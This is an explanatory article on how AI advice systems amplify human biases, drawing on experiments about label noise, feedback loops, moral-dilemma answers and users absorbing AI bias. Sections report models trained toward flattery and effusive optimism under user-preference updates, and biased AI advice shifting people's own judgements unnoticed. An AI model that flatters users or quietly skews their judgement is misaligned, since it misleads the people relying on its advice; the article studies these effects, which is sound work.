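# How AI advice can amplify human bias, and whether more diverse data, domains and research teams reduce it

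## What is AI advice, and what counts as amplifying a bias?

An AI advice system is software that tells a person what to do or believe in a particular case. Most such systems learn from records of human choices or from human writing, and they pick up the errors and prejudices in that material. Under some conditions, their advice reproduces these biases in a stronger form, which researchers call bias amplification. Common proposals for reducing it include using more varied training data, building and testing systems across more areas of life, and making development teams more diverse. Whether any of these helps depends a good deal on the kind of bias and where it entered the system.

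AI advice comes in three broad forms. Some systems score options. For example, a hiring tool gives each applicant a number, and a recruiter treats the ranking as advice on whom to interview. Other systems choose from a set of existing items. A savings app may hold a few dozen tips and show each customer one. A social media feed selects posts in a similar way, though few people would call that advice. Chatbots write the advice themselves. They run on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and no pre-approved list limits what they can recommend. These forms can overlap. Employers already use language models to screen job applicants, according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026). Every one of these systems has an advice selection step, in which it chooses one piece of advice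 from those it could give.

Good counts of use exist mainly for chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, though the growth is approximate because Pew changed the question in between. One adult in five uses them for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million chats with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 chats, and in roughly 6% of those, some 38,000, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude's users are not a representative sample, and the definition leaves out requests for general information, which can influence a decision just as much. None of these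 figures covers rankings and feeds, where people may not realise that software is advising them.

### Where a bias can enter

Suppose someone whose back has ached for three weeks asks an AI system whether to see a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, found that 15% of US adults say they use chatbots to help make this decision. Before the person asks, the system's developers have made most of the choices that shape its reply.

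Developers begin by choosing a target, the quantity the system should predict or maximise. A user seeking medical advice needs a forecast of whether a doctor would find something worth treating. That is expensive to establish, so developers tend to use something easier to record, such as whether users liked the answer or what doctors did in earlier cases. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the pain medication a doctor prescribed is used as a measure of the patient's pain. If doctors prescribe less to one group for the same pain, a system that predicts prescriptions perfectly will underestimate that group's pain.

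Bias can also enter through the data or the labels (the answers attached to the training examples). Records of a condition may cover only patients whose doctors thought their cases serious enough for further screening, so people who stayed at home with a sore back are missing. More data can make up for a shortage of examples but does not correct biased labels, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses smiles more often on women's faces, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a tool that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it rates women lower. Collecting more examples of women doesn't help him, because his labels are ratings that people gave the candidates, and the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

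Training then fits a model to the examples. A single model can serve some people badly even when the data are sound. Suresh and Guttag note that men and women with similar underlying conditions often show different symptoms and get worse in different ways. Chatbots usually also go through preference training, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer or that fit written principles. If raters prefer reassuring answers, the model will become more likely to tell people that back pain gets better on its own.

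At advice selection, suppose the finished model estimates a 12% chance of a serious cause. The advice then depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off at 10%, the user is told to see a doctor, and with one at 15%, to wait another fortnight. The cut-off can also affect bias. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined an image-recognition model that identified the person as a man in 75.6% of pictures when the true share was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off until the shares matched, the measured growth in gender bias between data and predictions fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A correction designed to reduce this growth had only brought it down to 0.021. A chatbot usually has no visible cut-off and selects its advice as it writes, which makes this step harder to inspect.

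Finally, the user may follow the advice, ignore it, or remember it as a rule for next time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised language models, participants spent a week asking chatbots for advice and then rated how comfortable they felt asking various sources. They were more comfortable with the chatbot than with friends, acquaintances or subject-matter experts, by over 0.6 standard deviations even for friends and experts. This suggests that many users will come back, though it doesn't show that they follow the advice.

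### Systematic error, social bias and value mismatch

Researchers often use the word "bias" loosely. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition. When discussing AI advice, it helps to distinguish three meanings of the word, mainly because they differ in whether anyone can check them.

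Bias here means a systematic error, one that leans in one direction and does not average out over many cases. Glickman and Sharot (2024) use the word this way in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They compute bias as the share of cases that people put in a category minus the true share, which they set at 50% in their face-judging task. Suppose a system advises 100 people with back pain, 50 of whom turn out to need a doctor. If it sends 60 people to a doctor, its bias is +10 percentage points. An inaccurate system can still have zero bias if it sends 50 people, including 20 who don't need a doctor, and keeps 20 at home who do, because these errors cancel out.

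Social bias is a bias for or against a group of people. Suppose the 100 people are half women and half men, with 25 in each half needing a doctor, and the system sends 20 women and 30 men. The total is right, so the bias shows only when the groups are counted separately. Knowing the correct numbers does not always settle whether a result is biased. Suresh and Guttag point out that women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Google still changed its results to show more women.

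*Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) observes that an algorithm can reproduce an injustice accurately. Calling an accurate result biased requires a further standard, which *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) describes as the world as it should be, rather than as it is. People have to choose and defend that standard. The best-known definition of a biased computer system, which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave in 1996, requires that the system discriminate "systematically and unfairly", and data can establish only that the discrimination is systematic.

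A value mismatch is a gap between the values the advice assumes and those of the person who receives it. Suppose a 24-year-old asks a chatbot whether to take a job in a distant city when her parents expect her to stay nearby and help. The chatbot advises her to put her career first. Someone who ranks personal choice above family duty may find this sensible, while someone who ranks duty higher may find it poor advice, and neither is wrong about the facts. Later events will not settle the disagreement either, because being happy after she moves would not show that her duty to her parents mattered less.

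Researchers can still ask people what they value and measure how far the advice lies from it. But the result depends on whom they ask, and moving the advice closer to one user may move it further from another. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is normal for chatbots. A law or a benchmark can supply a standard for a system that makes decisions, but in general use of a language model "nothing supplies the standard". The paper therefore proposes asking what position a model's text is written from, rather than how biased the model is. That seems right for the question about leaving home but too strong for the sore back, where a doctor's findings can show that the chatbot was wrong. The paper does allow that bias is measurable in some limited situations, such as the pronouns a model inserts into template documents.

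### Measuring amplification

Amplification is the bias in the output minus the bias in the input. In an invented example with the same 100 people, 50 need a doctor, but the nurses who supply the training labels mark only 46 as needing one. Two companies each build a system from those labels, and one group of users then uses system B for some weeks.

| | Sent to a doctor, out of 100 | Bias (points) | Amplification (points) |
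|---|---|---|---|
| True need | 50 | 0 | |
| Nurses' labels | 46 | −4 | |
| Advice from system A | 46 | −4 | 0, against the labels |
| Advice from system B | 38 | −12 | 8, against the labels |
| Users' own judgement before B | 49 | −1 | |
| Users' own judgement after B | 44 | −6 | 5, against their earlier judgement |

System A reproduces the nurses' bias and system B enlarges it. System B also passes its bias on, because its users now judge differently when they decide for themselves. A system can pass a bias on without enlarging it: users who began at −1 and spent their weeks with system A might well drift towards −4. The subtraction uses the size of each bias and ignores the sign, so it makes sense only when both lean the same way. (A swing from −4 to +4 would otherwise count as no change at all.)

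System A does not amplify bias by this measure, or under the definition in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), under which a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups more often than the training data would suggest. System A may still do harm, because it gives everyone who asks the same slightly stingy advice that one set of nurses would have given. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this limit. Their measure treats the correlations in the data as correct, so a perfectly accurate model scores zero, and they consider other measures better suited to judging whether a system distributes resources fairly.

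Measuring the original bias is harder than the table suggests, because the result can depend on which training images are counted. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared training images of people in 62 occupations with images generated by Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from written prompts. Women made up 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the program appears to amplify the bias. But the prompts did not mention gender, while many of the training captions did, and captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the occupation. For female mechanics, 68% of captions stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among the training images of engineers whose captions left gender out, women made up 10%, the same as in the generated images.

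Across all the occupations, amplification averaged 12.57 points on the simple comparison. It fell to 4.35 when Seshadri and colleagues kept only captions that resembled the prompts and did not state a gender, and to 0.68 when they used the captions as prompts. The last figure is a lower bound, since hardly anyone writes prompts like that, and a person who types a short prompt still gets the result with 10% women. Most of the apparent amplification, however, came from comparing unlike cases. Studies of chatbots probably have the same problem, because users ask short, vague questions that lack the context found in the training text.

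A figure for how much AI amplifies bias means little without the baseline it was measured against, so broad claims about amplification need some care. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that language models amplify human bias rather than merely mirror it, and that studies typically find effects exaggerated relative to both the training data and the humans who produced it. Those are two different baselines, and a system can exceed one without exceeding the other. They cite in support, among other works, a 2023 study of image generators by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, which Seshadri and colleagues read as using a third baseline, real-world statistics.

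Testing whether an AI passes its bias on to users requires measuring the decisions they make on their own, before and after using it. An audit of only the system's output would miss the change. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI, and the participants kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such decisions then enter the data for the next model, so the bias compounds from one generation to the next.

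## How does a small bias in the data become a larger one in the advice?

An AI system can enlarge a bias in its data even when nobody adds further prejudice. The first two stages of Glickman and Sharot's experiment show this in a task with known right answers, which makes the cause fairly easy to trace.

### The face-judging experiment

Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs of the same person in 50 steps, so they knew the correct answer for every array, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. They measured bias as the share of "more sad" answers minus the true share. Participants called 53.08% of the arrays more sad, a bias of about 3 percentage points. The bias was strongest in the first block of trials, when they called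 56.72% of the arrays more sad, and shrank as they went on.

In the second stage, the researchers trained a neural network for recognising images on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65.33% of them as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. The same network trained on the correct answers was right 96% of the time and had a bias of only 1 point, so the network's design was not at fault. A second group of people, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, did not enlarge the bias. They called 54.8% of the arrays more sad, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first group's result.

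The network was also slightly more accurate than the people it learned from, at 66% against 63%. The published figures imply that participants called about 66% of the truly sad arrays and 40% of the truly happy ones sad, while the network called about 81% and 49% sad. The network's accuracy rose more on the sad arrays than it fell on the happy ones, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement.

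### Why noisy labels and a single answer enlarge a bias

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network was using the bias to improve its predictions, and that this would help most when the labels were noisy, meaning randomly inconsistent. They tested this by training the network on different sets of labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels (points) | Network's agreement with its labels | Bias of the network (points) |
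|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 92% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 69% | 15 |
| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 53% | 50 |

The three biased sets all have a 3-point bias, but the network's bias ranges from 3 to 50 points. With random labels, it classified every array as more sad.

In the random case, nothing in the picture helps to predict the label, and 53% of the labels are "sad". If a system answers "sad" in a share q of cases, its chance of matching the label is 0.53q + 0.47(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.47 + 0.06q. This rises with q, so the best policy is to answer "sad" every time and match 53% of the labels, exactly the agreement in the table. A system that answered "sad" in 53% of cases would match 50.2% of the labels and keep the bias at 3 points. Training rewards agreement with the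 labels, so it favors always answering "sad", which raises agreement by less than 3 points and bias by 47.

With nearly correct labels, the picture settles almost every case and the slight lean towards "sad" rarely tips an answer. The participants' labels lie somewhere in between. Take an invented set of 100 arrays in which 35 are plainly sad, 35 are plainly happy and 30 are hard to tell. People label the plain ones correctly and call the unclear ones sad 60% of the time, which makes 35 + 18 = 53 "sad" labels. A system that gives the likeliest label for each array calls all 30 unclear ones sad and ends up with 65. (The numbers are chosen to match the experiment. The real participants made many more mistakes.)

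A small bias grows when the evidence in many cases is too weak to outweigh it and the system must give one answer to each case. Label noise alone would not have amplified the participants' bias. If they had mislabelled all arrays of the same kind at the same rate, calling each truly sad array sad 66% of the time and each truly happy one sad 40% of the time, the most common label would have been right for both kinds, and a system that learned to give that label would have had no bias.

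Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a general version of this for an idealised choice between two labels. The growth in bias depends on how much commoner one label is and on how far apart the evidence for the two labels lies, measured in standard deviations. For a label that is right 53% of the time, their formula gives the following results for the most accurate classifier possible:

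| Distance between the two kinds of case (standard deviations) | How often the classifier gives the commoner label |
|---|---|
| 3 | 53% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 89% |

Removing this part of the bias would make the classifier less accurate. Leino and colleagues also found a second part that developers can remove without this loss. When there are too few examples, standard training gives too much weight to weak clues. If most of those clues point towards one label, the classifier predicts that label too often, even when both labels are equally common. This effect shrinks as the training set grows. In image recognition, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* found that more data reduced amplification once the training set passed a certain size. But amplification was also low with very small training sets, probably because the model had not yet learned the bias.

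Something similar can happen to minority groups within the data. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training can produce a model that has mostly learned the majority's traits, and that learning the minority's traits requires at least a certain amount of additional training.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which predates the face experiment, trained a model to describe what people in ordinary photographs were doing. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the model's predictions. Across all activities, the gender imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities that already leaned heavily towards one gender. These pictures do contain evidence of gender, so the model had less need to guess from the training proportions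 than a network trained on random labels. But it described the activity and the person together, and when the person cooking was hard to make out, "woman" was more likely to be right.

The same arithmetic applies to advice. Suppose doctors split 53 to 47 in favour of waiting when they see patients with three-week backaches and similar records. A system that gives each patient the most likely answer would tell all of them to wait, whereas patients who each asked a doctor would get a mix of answers. The system could avoid this by telling patients that doctors are almost evenly divided, but many users want a straight answer.

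### Language models and moral advice

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so in principle a chatbot could vary its answers in proportion to their likelihood instead of always giving the most likely one. Models vary greatly in whether they do this. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had ten recent models rate the two courses of action in moral dilemmas, which gave each model a stance between −1 and 1, and then made them choose. A fitted quantity s describes how sharply the choice follows the stance. Leaving aside effects of wording, the chance of choosing the favoured course is 1/(1 + e^(−stance/s)). Estimates of s ran from 0.03 to 0.95. With a stance of 0.1, a model at the low end would choose the favoured course 97% of the time and one at the high end 53%, even though every model ran at the same randomness setting. Some models therefore turn a weak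 preference into a nearly uniform answer. However, Huang measured the stance from each model's own ratings, so the study doesn't show how far that stance had already moved from the human text.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes the design in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first of four studies, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models answered 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now several generations old. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

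The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for inaction even when acting would do more good, than people did. The difference was particularly clear in questions about helping others, such as whether someone should leave a job they hate but that helps a lot of people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option in such questions about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

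The models also leaned towards answering "no". In a second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice sometimes called for "yes" and sometimes for "no". A third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In that study, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. A user who asks one of these models "Should I move out?" and later "Should I stay?" may get a "no" both times.

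The baseline here was people who answered the same questions, not the models' training text, so the models' extra bias may not have grown from a smaller one in the data. People's lean towards "no", in particular, was so slight that the models' lean looks more like a new bias than an enlarged one.

Omission bias is not always a mistake. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people often do well by relying on such biases, so developers who want to remove them must first decide which ones a model should keep. An adviser who knows little about a user's life may have good reason to be wary of recommending drastic action. Advice that changes when the user rephrases the question is much harder to defend.

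### Does preference training cause these biases?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that had only learned to predict text showed neither bias. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed both strongly. A third version, Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. Maier, who co-wrote the paper, told Dolan that trying to make the model fit the company's and its users' idea of a good chatbot had "induced the biases documented in our paper".

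That is reasonable evidence for one family of models. The comparison with Centaur also suggests that not all further training produces these biases. But chatbot tuning has several stages, and the comparison does not separate the effect of preference training from the effects of the other stages. The original model could also already have a bias that appears only once tuning teaches it to answer questions.

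Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found support for that second possibility. To test whether the tuning data was responsible for the biases, they swapped the tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose biases had changed in different ways during tuning. Across 32 cognitive biases, models that shared their original training resembled each other more than models that shared tuning data. Random variation between training runs made only a small difference.

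The two findings are compatible if the original training determines which biases a model is prone to and tuning brings them out. Neither shows what preference training does by itself, since Itzhak and colleagues swapped sets of instructions and example answers, which are used in a different stage from training on ratings. Cheung and colleagues' comparison is more direct evidence about the lean towards "no" and the preference for inaction, because it tested those two biases.

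### How far the question's format is to blame

All these results depend on how researchers ask their questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that had asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the preferences of one model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, almost entirely reversed. It now nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so its apparent moral preference had largely been a preference for a label. Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld.

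Their objection was to Takemoto's study. It also bears on the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, but in different ways. The bias towards "no" is already an effect of question format, so more evidence that format matters supports the finding but changes what it means. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal and linguistic questions. In English, turning a neutral choice into a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%. When the question became "Do you disagree…?", so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still answered "no" more often, which a model really inclined to disapprove would not do. In German and Polish there was no consistent pattern.

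Huang's study separates the possible causes more fully, using 1.35 million answers to twenty dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest apparent lean towards "no", at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The word "no" itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and the order of the options for 0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting a proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna, run without reasoning, looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, but it leaned towards the approving verdict by 0.42 once Huang balanced out the labels and their order. So the lean towards "no" in the older models is not a fixed trait of language models, and a test that only reverses the question can miss a large bias.

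The models' judgments may still be stable. Huang also had the models give their decisions in free text, which other models then classified. The models chose one side in 97.5% of responses, and their decisions agreed closely with their earlier ratings (median correlation 0.87). Many people seeking advice describe a situation and get a few paragraphs back, so free-text answers are probably a better guide to everyday use than a forced "yes" or "no".

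The objection is weaker for omission bias, but it still applies. Cheung and colleagues found the bias across different wordings and types of dilemma, which a simple preference for one label would not explain. But Huang's scale runs from following a moral rule to weighing costs and benefits, not from inaction to action, so it is unclear how much of the preference for inaction would remain in free-form advice from current models.

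### When advice returns as training data

The bias can grow again if a model's output becomes training data for the next model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with a collection of photographs of women in healthcare that has twice as many nurses as doctors. When a new photograph could show either, a model that always gives the most likely label tags it "nurse". Users post the tagged pictures, the developer retrains the model on them, and the share of pictures labelled "nurse" rises in the next collection. If the model tagged only two thirds of the new pictures "nurse", the share would stay the same.

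The loop need not run away, because people also go on adding labels of their own. Suppose people supply a share h of the new examples, with the same bias as at the start, and the model supplies the rest. Each retrained model adds an amount δ to the bias of its training data. When the loop settles, the extra bias b in the output must equal what the model's own earlier labels carry back, plus the new addition:

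b = (1 − h)b + δ, so b = δ/h

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is an upper limit, as long as δ does not increase as the dataset grows. If each model adds 2 points and people label a fifth of the new examples, the extra bias cannot exceed 10 points. If people label none of them, the formula sets no limit.

Their experiments showed both outcomes. The first used a collection in which half of the pictures showed dogs, and the model reproduced that proportion well. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 points. The second used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model predicted women 90% of the time, so δ was 20 points and the formula could not rule out further amplification. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, and it still reached 95% when people labelled half of the new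 pictures. For activities that leaned towards men, the predictions shifted further towards men.

Text models also amplify a bias more when they look for the single likeliest answer. Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own sentence endings and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model chose words partly at random, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the likeliest ending.

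Two studies from 2026 tested newer language models and came to rather different conclusions. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on short biographies from 28 occupations and then, for five rounds, on biographies it had largely written itself. They scored how unequally the model recognised the occupations of men and women. When the model continued real opening lines and carried its training over from round to round, the score rose from 13.18 to 19.38. It had already reached 15.84 after the first round, while the result on a general knowledge test had barely moved, so a developer checking only general quality would have missed the change. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the model slowed the increase but did not stop it. With a different way of generating the biographies, however, the score rose to 18.82 and then fell back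 to 13.45, by which time the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. In one set of experiments, this output was replies to people's dilemmas about work, health and life in general. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. They rarely grew, and a small change in the data could prevent growth. One model's optimism grew when its first training set had 24 examples but died out when the set had 26. In another set of experiments, with free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Models whose traits did grow often became incoherent, and one eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis.

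The formula may explain why the two results differ. Roe and colleagues' models had no fresh human examples in later rounds, but a model that only copies a trait from its training data doesn't strengthen it, so δ is close to zero and the trait barely grows from round to round. The biography model had to decide uncertain cases, where an association between occupation and gender could change the answer. This is only one possible explanation, because the studies also differed in their models, methods and measures.

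Preference training was the exception in Roe and colleagues' work. They simulated users who always preferred the latest model's answers to the original model's, and updated the same model each round. Each update rewarded whatever distinguished the latest answers from the original ones, so the model grew steadily more optimistic and its tone more mystical and effusive, in some runs to an extreme. This growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model. Real users would probably tire of a trait before it became that extreme. But companies do update chatbots using users' ratings, and people may well favour warmth or agreement for many rounds before they object.

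The limit in Taori and Hashimoto's formula also depends on people keeping their original bias when they supply new labels. If biased advice shifts their judgement, as it did in the next stage of Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the share of labels that people supply will no longer keep the bias within that limit.

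## Does biased advice make the people who use it more biased?

Biased advice makes its users more biased only if the bias appears in judgements they make on their own. A person can follow biased advice on one decision and then judge the next case just as they would have before. Most experiments record what people decide while they can see the advice, which is a weaker test. The last stage of Glickman and Sharot's face experiment comes closer to measuring people's own judgement, because participants gave an answer before they saw each piece of advice.

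### How people learned the bias

Fifty new participants first judged 150 arrays of faces on their own. They called 49.9% of the arrays more sad, so they began with practically no bias. They then judged another 300 arrays in six blocks, with advice from the neural network, which had learned a 15-point bias towards "sad" from noisy human labels. For each array, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of those where it matched. In a separate test, people who got a second chance to answer without any advice changed 4% of their answers.

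People's first answers, given before they saw the network's, show what they learned from the network, while switching shows only that they followed it. Across the six blocks, people called 56.3% of the arrays more sad in their first answers. That share rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, by which point they had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias.

Another 50 people went through the same procedure with human advisers. These participants switched their answers in only 11.3% of disagreements, and their first answers hardly changed, from 50.6% "sad" at the start to 51.5% with advice. But the human advisers leaned towards "sad" by only about 5 points, so there was less bias to pick up. To separate the effect of the advice from that of people's beliefs about its source, Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups of 50 with the AI and human labels swapped.

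| Source of the advice | Label on the advice | Switched when the adviser disagreed | Rise in "sad" first answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | "AI" | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| Network | "Person" | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| People | "AI" | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | "Person" | 11.3% | 0.9 |

Whether people switched to the adviser's answer depended mostly on how the adviser was labelled. They switched in about a third of disagreements when they thought the adviser was an AI, even if the answers came from other people. What they learned depended more on the advice itself, and the label's effect on learning emerged only over successive blocks. The network's answers were more biased than the human ones and probably more consistent, which would make the pattern easier to learn.

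Participants had reason to learn from the network, which was slightly more accurate than the people who had supplied its labels, but they had no easy way to take on its skill without its bias. All of this happened within one session, while participants could still see the network's answer to every array, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. In Vicente and Matute's diagnosis task, people kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped, so a learned bias can outlast the advice at least for a while.

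### Accurate advice makes people more accurate

The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In a second task, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they worked with three simple algorithms for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct answer, one was too high by 25 points on average, and one was noisy, with errors of about the same size but in both directions. On each trial, participants gave their own estimate, decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer, and only then saw its answer.

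| Algorithm | Bias in participants' own estimates (points) | Average error of those estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Accurate | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| Biased | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Noisy | 1.2 | 14.4 |

Only the biased algorithm made people reliably more biased, and only the accurate one made them reliably more accurate. Both changes were small after 30 trials but grew when new groups of 50 people spent five blocks with a single algorithm. Bias rose by an average of 5.0 points in the group with the biased algorithm, and average error fell by 3.6 points in the group with the accurate one. Removing bias from an advice system could therefore prevent harm and also make its users more accurate, since they may learn from the better answers.

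The biased algorithm made people's estimates drift upwards but left their average error almost unchanged. An employer who checked only whether staff were as accurate as before would have missed the drift.

Participants also seem to have missed the biased algorithm's influence on them. Afterwards, they rated the accurate algorithm's influence about one point higher than the biased one's on a seven-point scale. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had influenced people equally. But this compares a change in bias with a change in error, which are different quantities, so the exact equality deserves little weight. More convincingly, participants rated the biased algorithm as no more influential than the noisy one, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates.

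### Pictures as well as advice

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people pick up a bias from AI output that gives no advice. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 of the 100 pictures showed white men. Fifty participants then did a task 100 times in which they chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. The participants then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose a white man 32.4% of the time before viewing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group of 50, who viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

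Brief exposure changed people's answers, at least for the next few minutes. It is less clear that the new answers were worse. Glickman and Sharot cite figures in which men of all ethnicities make up 44.3% of US financial managers, so white men must make up less than that, but there is no single correct rate for choosing white men when the question is "who is most likely?" Some participants may also have guessed what the pictures were for, and comparing them with a control group that saw abstract patterns cannot rule this out.

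### Following a biased adviser in hiring

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch a biased system. The University of Washington's account of a hiring experiment cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The experiment, described in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), tested how well such reviewers resist the influence of a racially biased system.

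The researchers recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. In each of four rounds, participants saw five CVs and picked three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves so they could set the bias exactly.

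In the first round, participants had no recommendations and chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. They did the same when the recommendations were neutral. When the recommendations were moderately biased, at rates the team had derived from its earlier study of three real AI systems, participants' choices leaned towards whichever group the recommendations favoured. When the bias was severe and the system recommended candidates of only one race, participants still followed it about 90% of the time, though some may have noticed the bias.

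Biased recommendations probably had close to their maximum influence in this study. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the AI, and they weren't recruiters who would have to work with the person they hired. The round without AI came first, so the study shows that people follow a biased system, but not whether doing so changes the choices they later make without it. Even if it doesn't, applicants can still be rejected because of the biased advice.

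Bias was 13% lower among participants who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task researchers use to look for associations people may not be aware of. In its account, the university does not specify whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Either way, the recommendations kept most of their effect.

### When advice amplified stereotypes and when it reversed them

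If people follow advice whichever way it leans, advice that leans against a prejudice might reduce it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people that tested this for gender stereotypes. Participants picked character traits that fitted their first impressions of strangers in photographs. Earlier raters had scored how strongly people associate each trait with men or with women, so the researchers could measure how stereotyped the choices were. After judging 24 faces, participants judged 24 new ones with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI.

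Without advice, every group leaned towards the stereotypes. This bias grew when the recommendations gave typically male traits to men and typically female traits to women. It reversed when the recommendations did the opposite, with participants picking more typically male traits for women than for men. In a later experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions around chosen traits, and descriptions built on neutral traits removed the bias. They did not remove it in the final experiment, where GPT-3.5 could paraphrase the traits, perhaps because participants then found fewer of the listed traits in the text.

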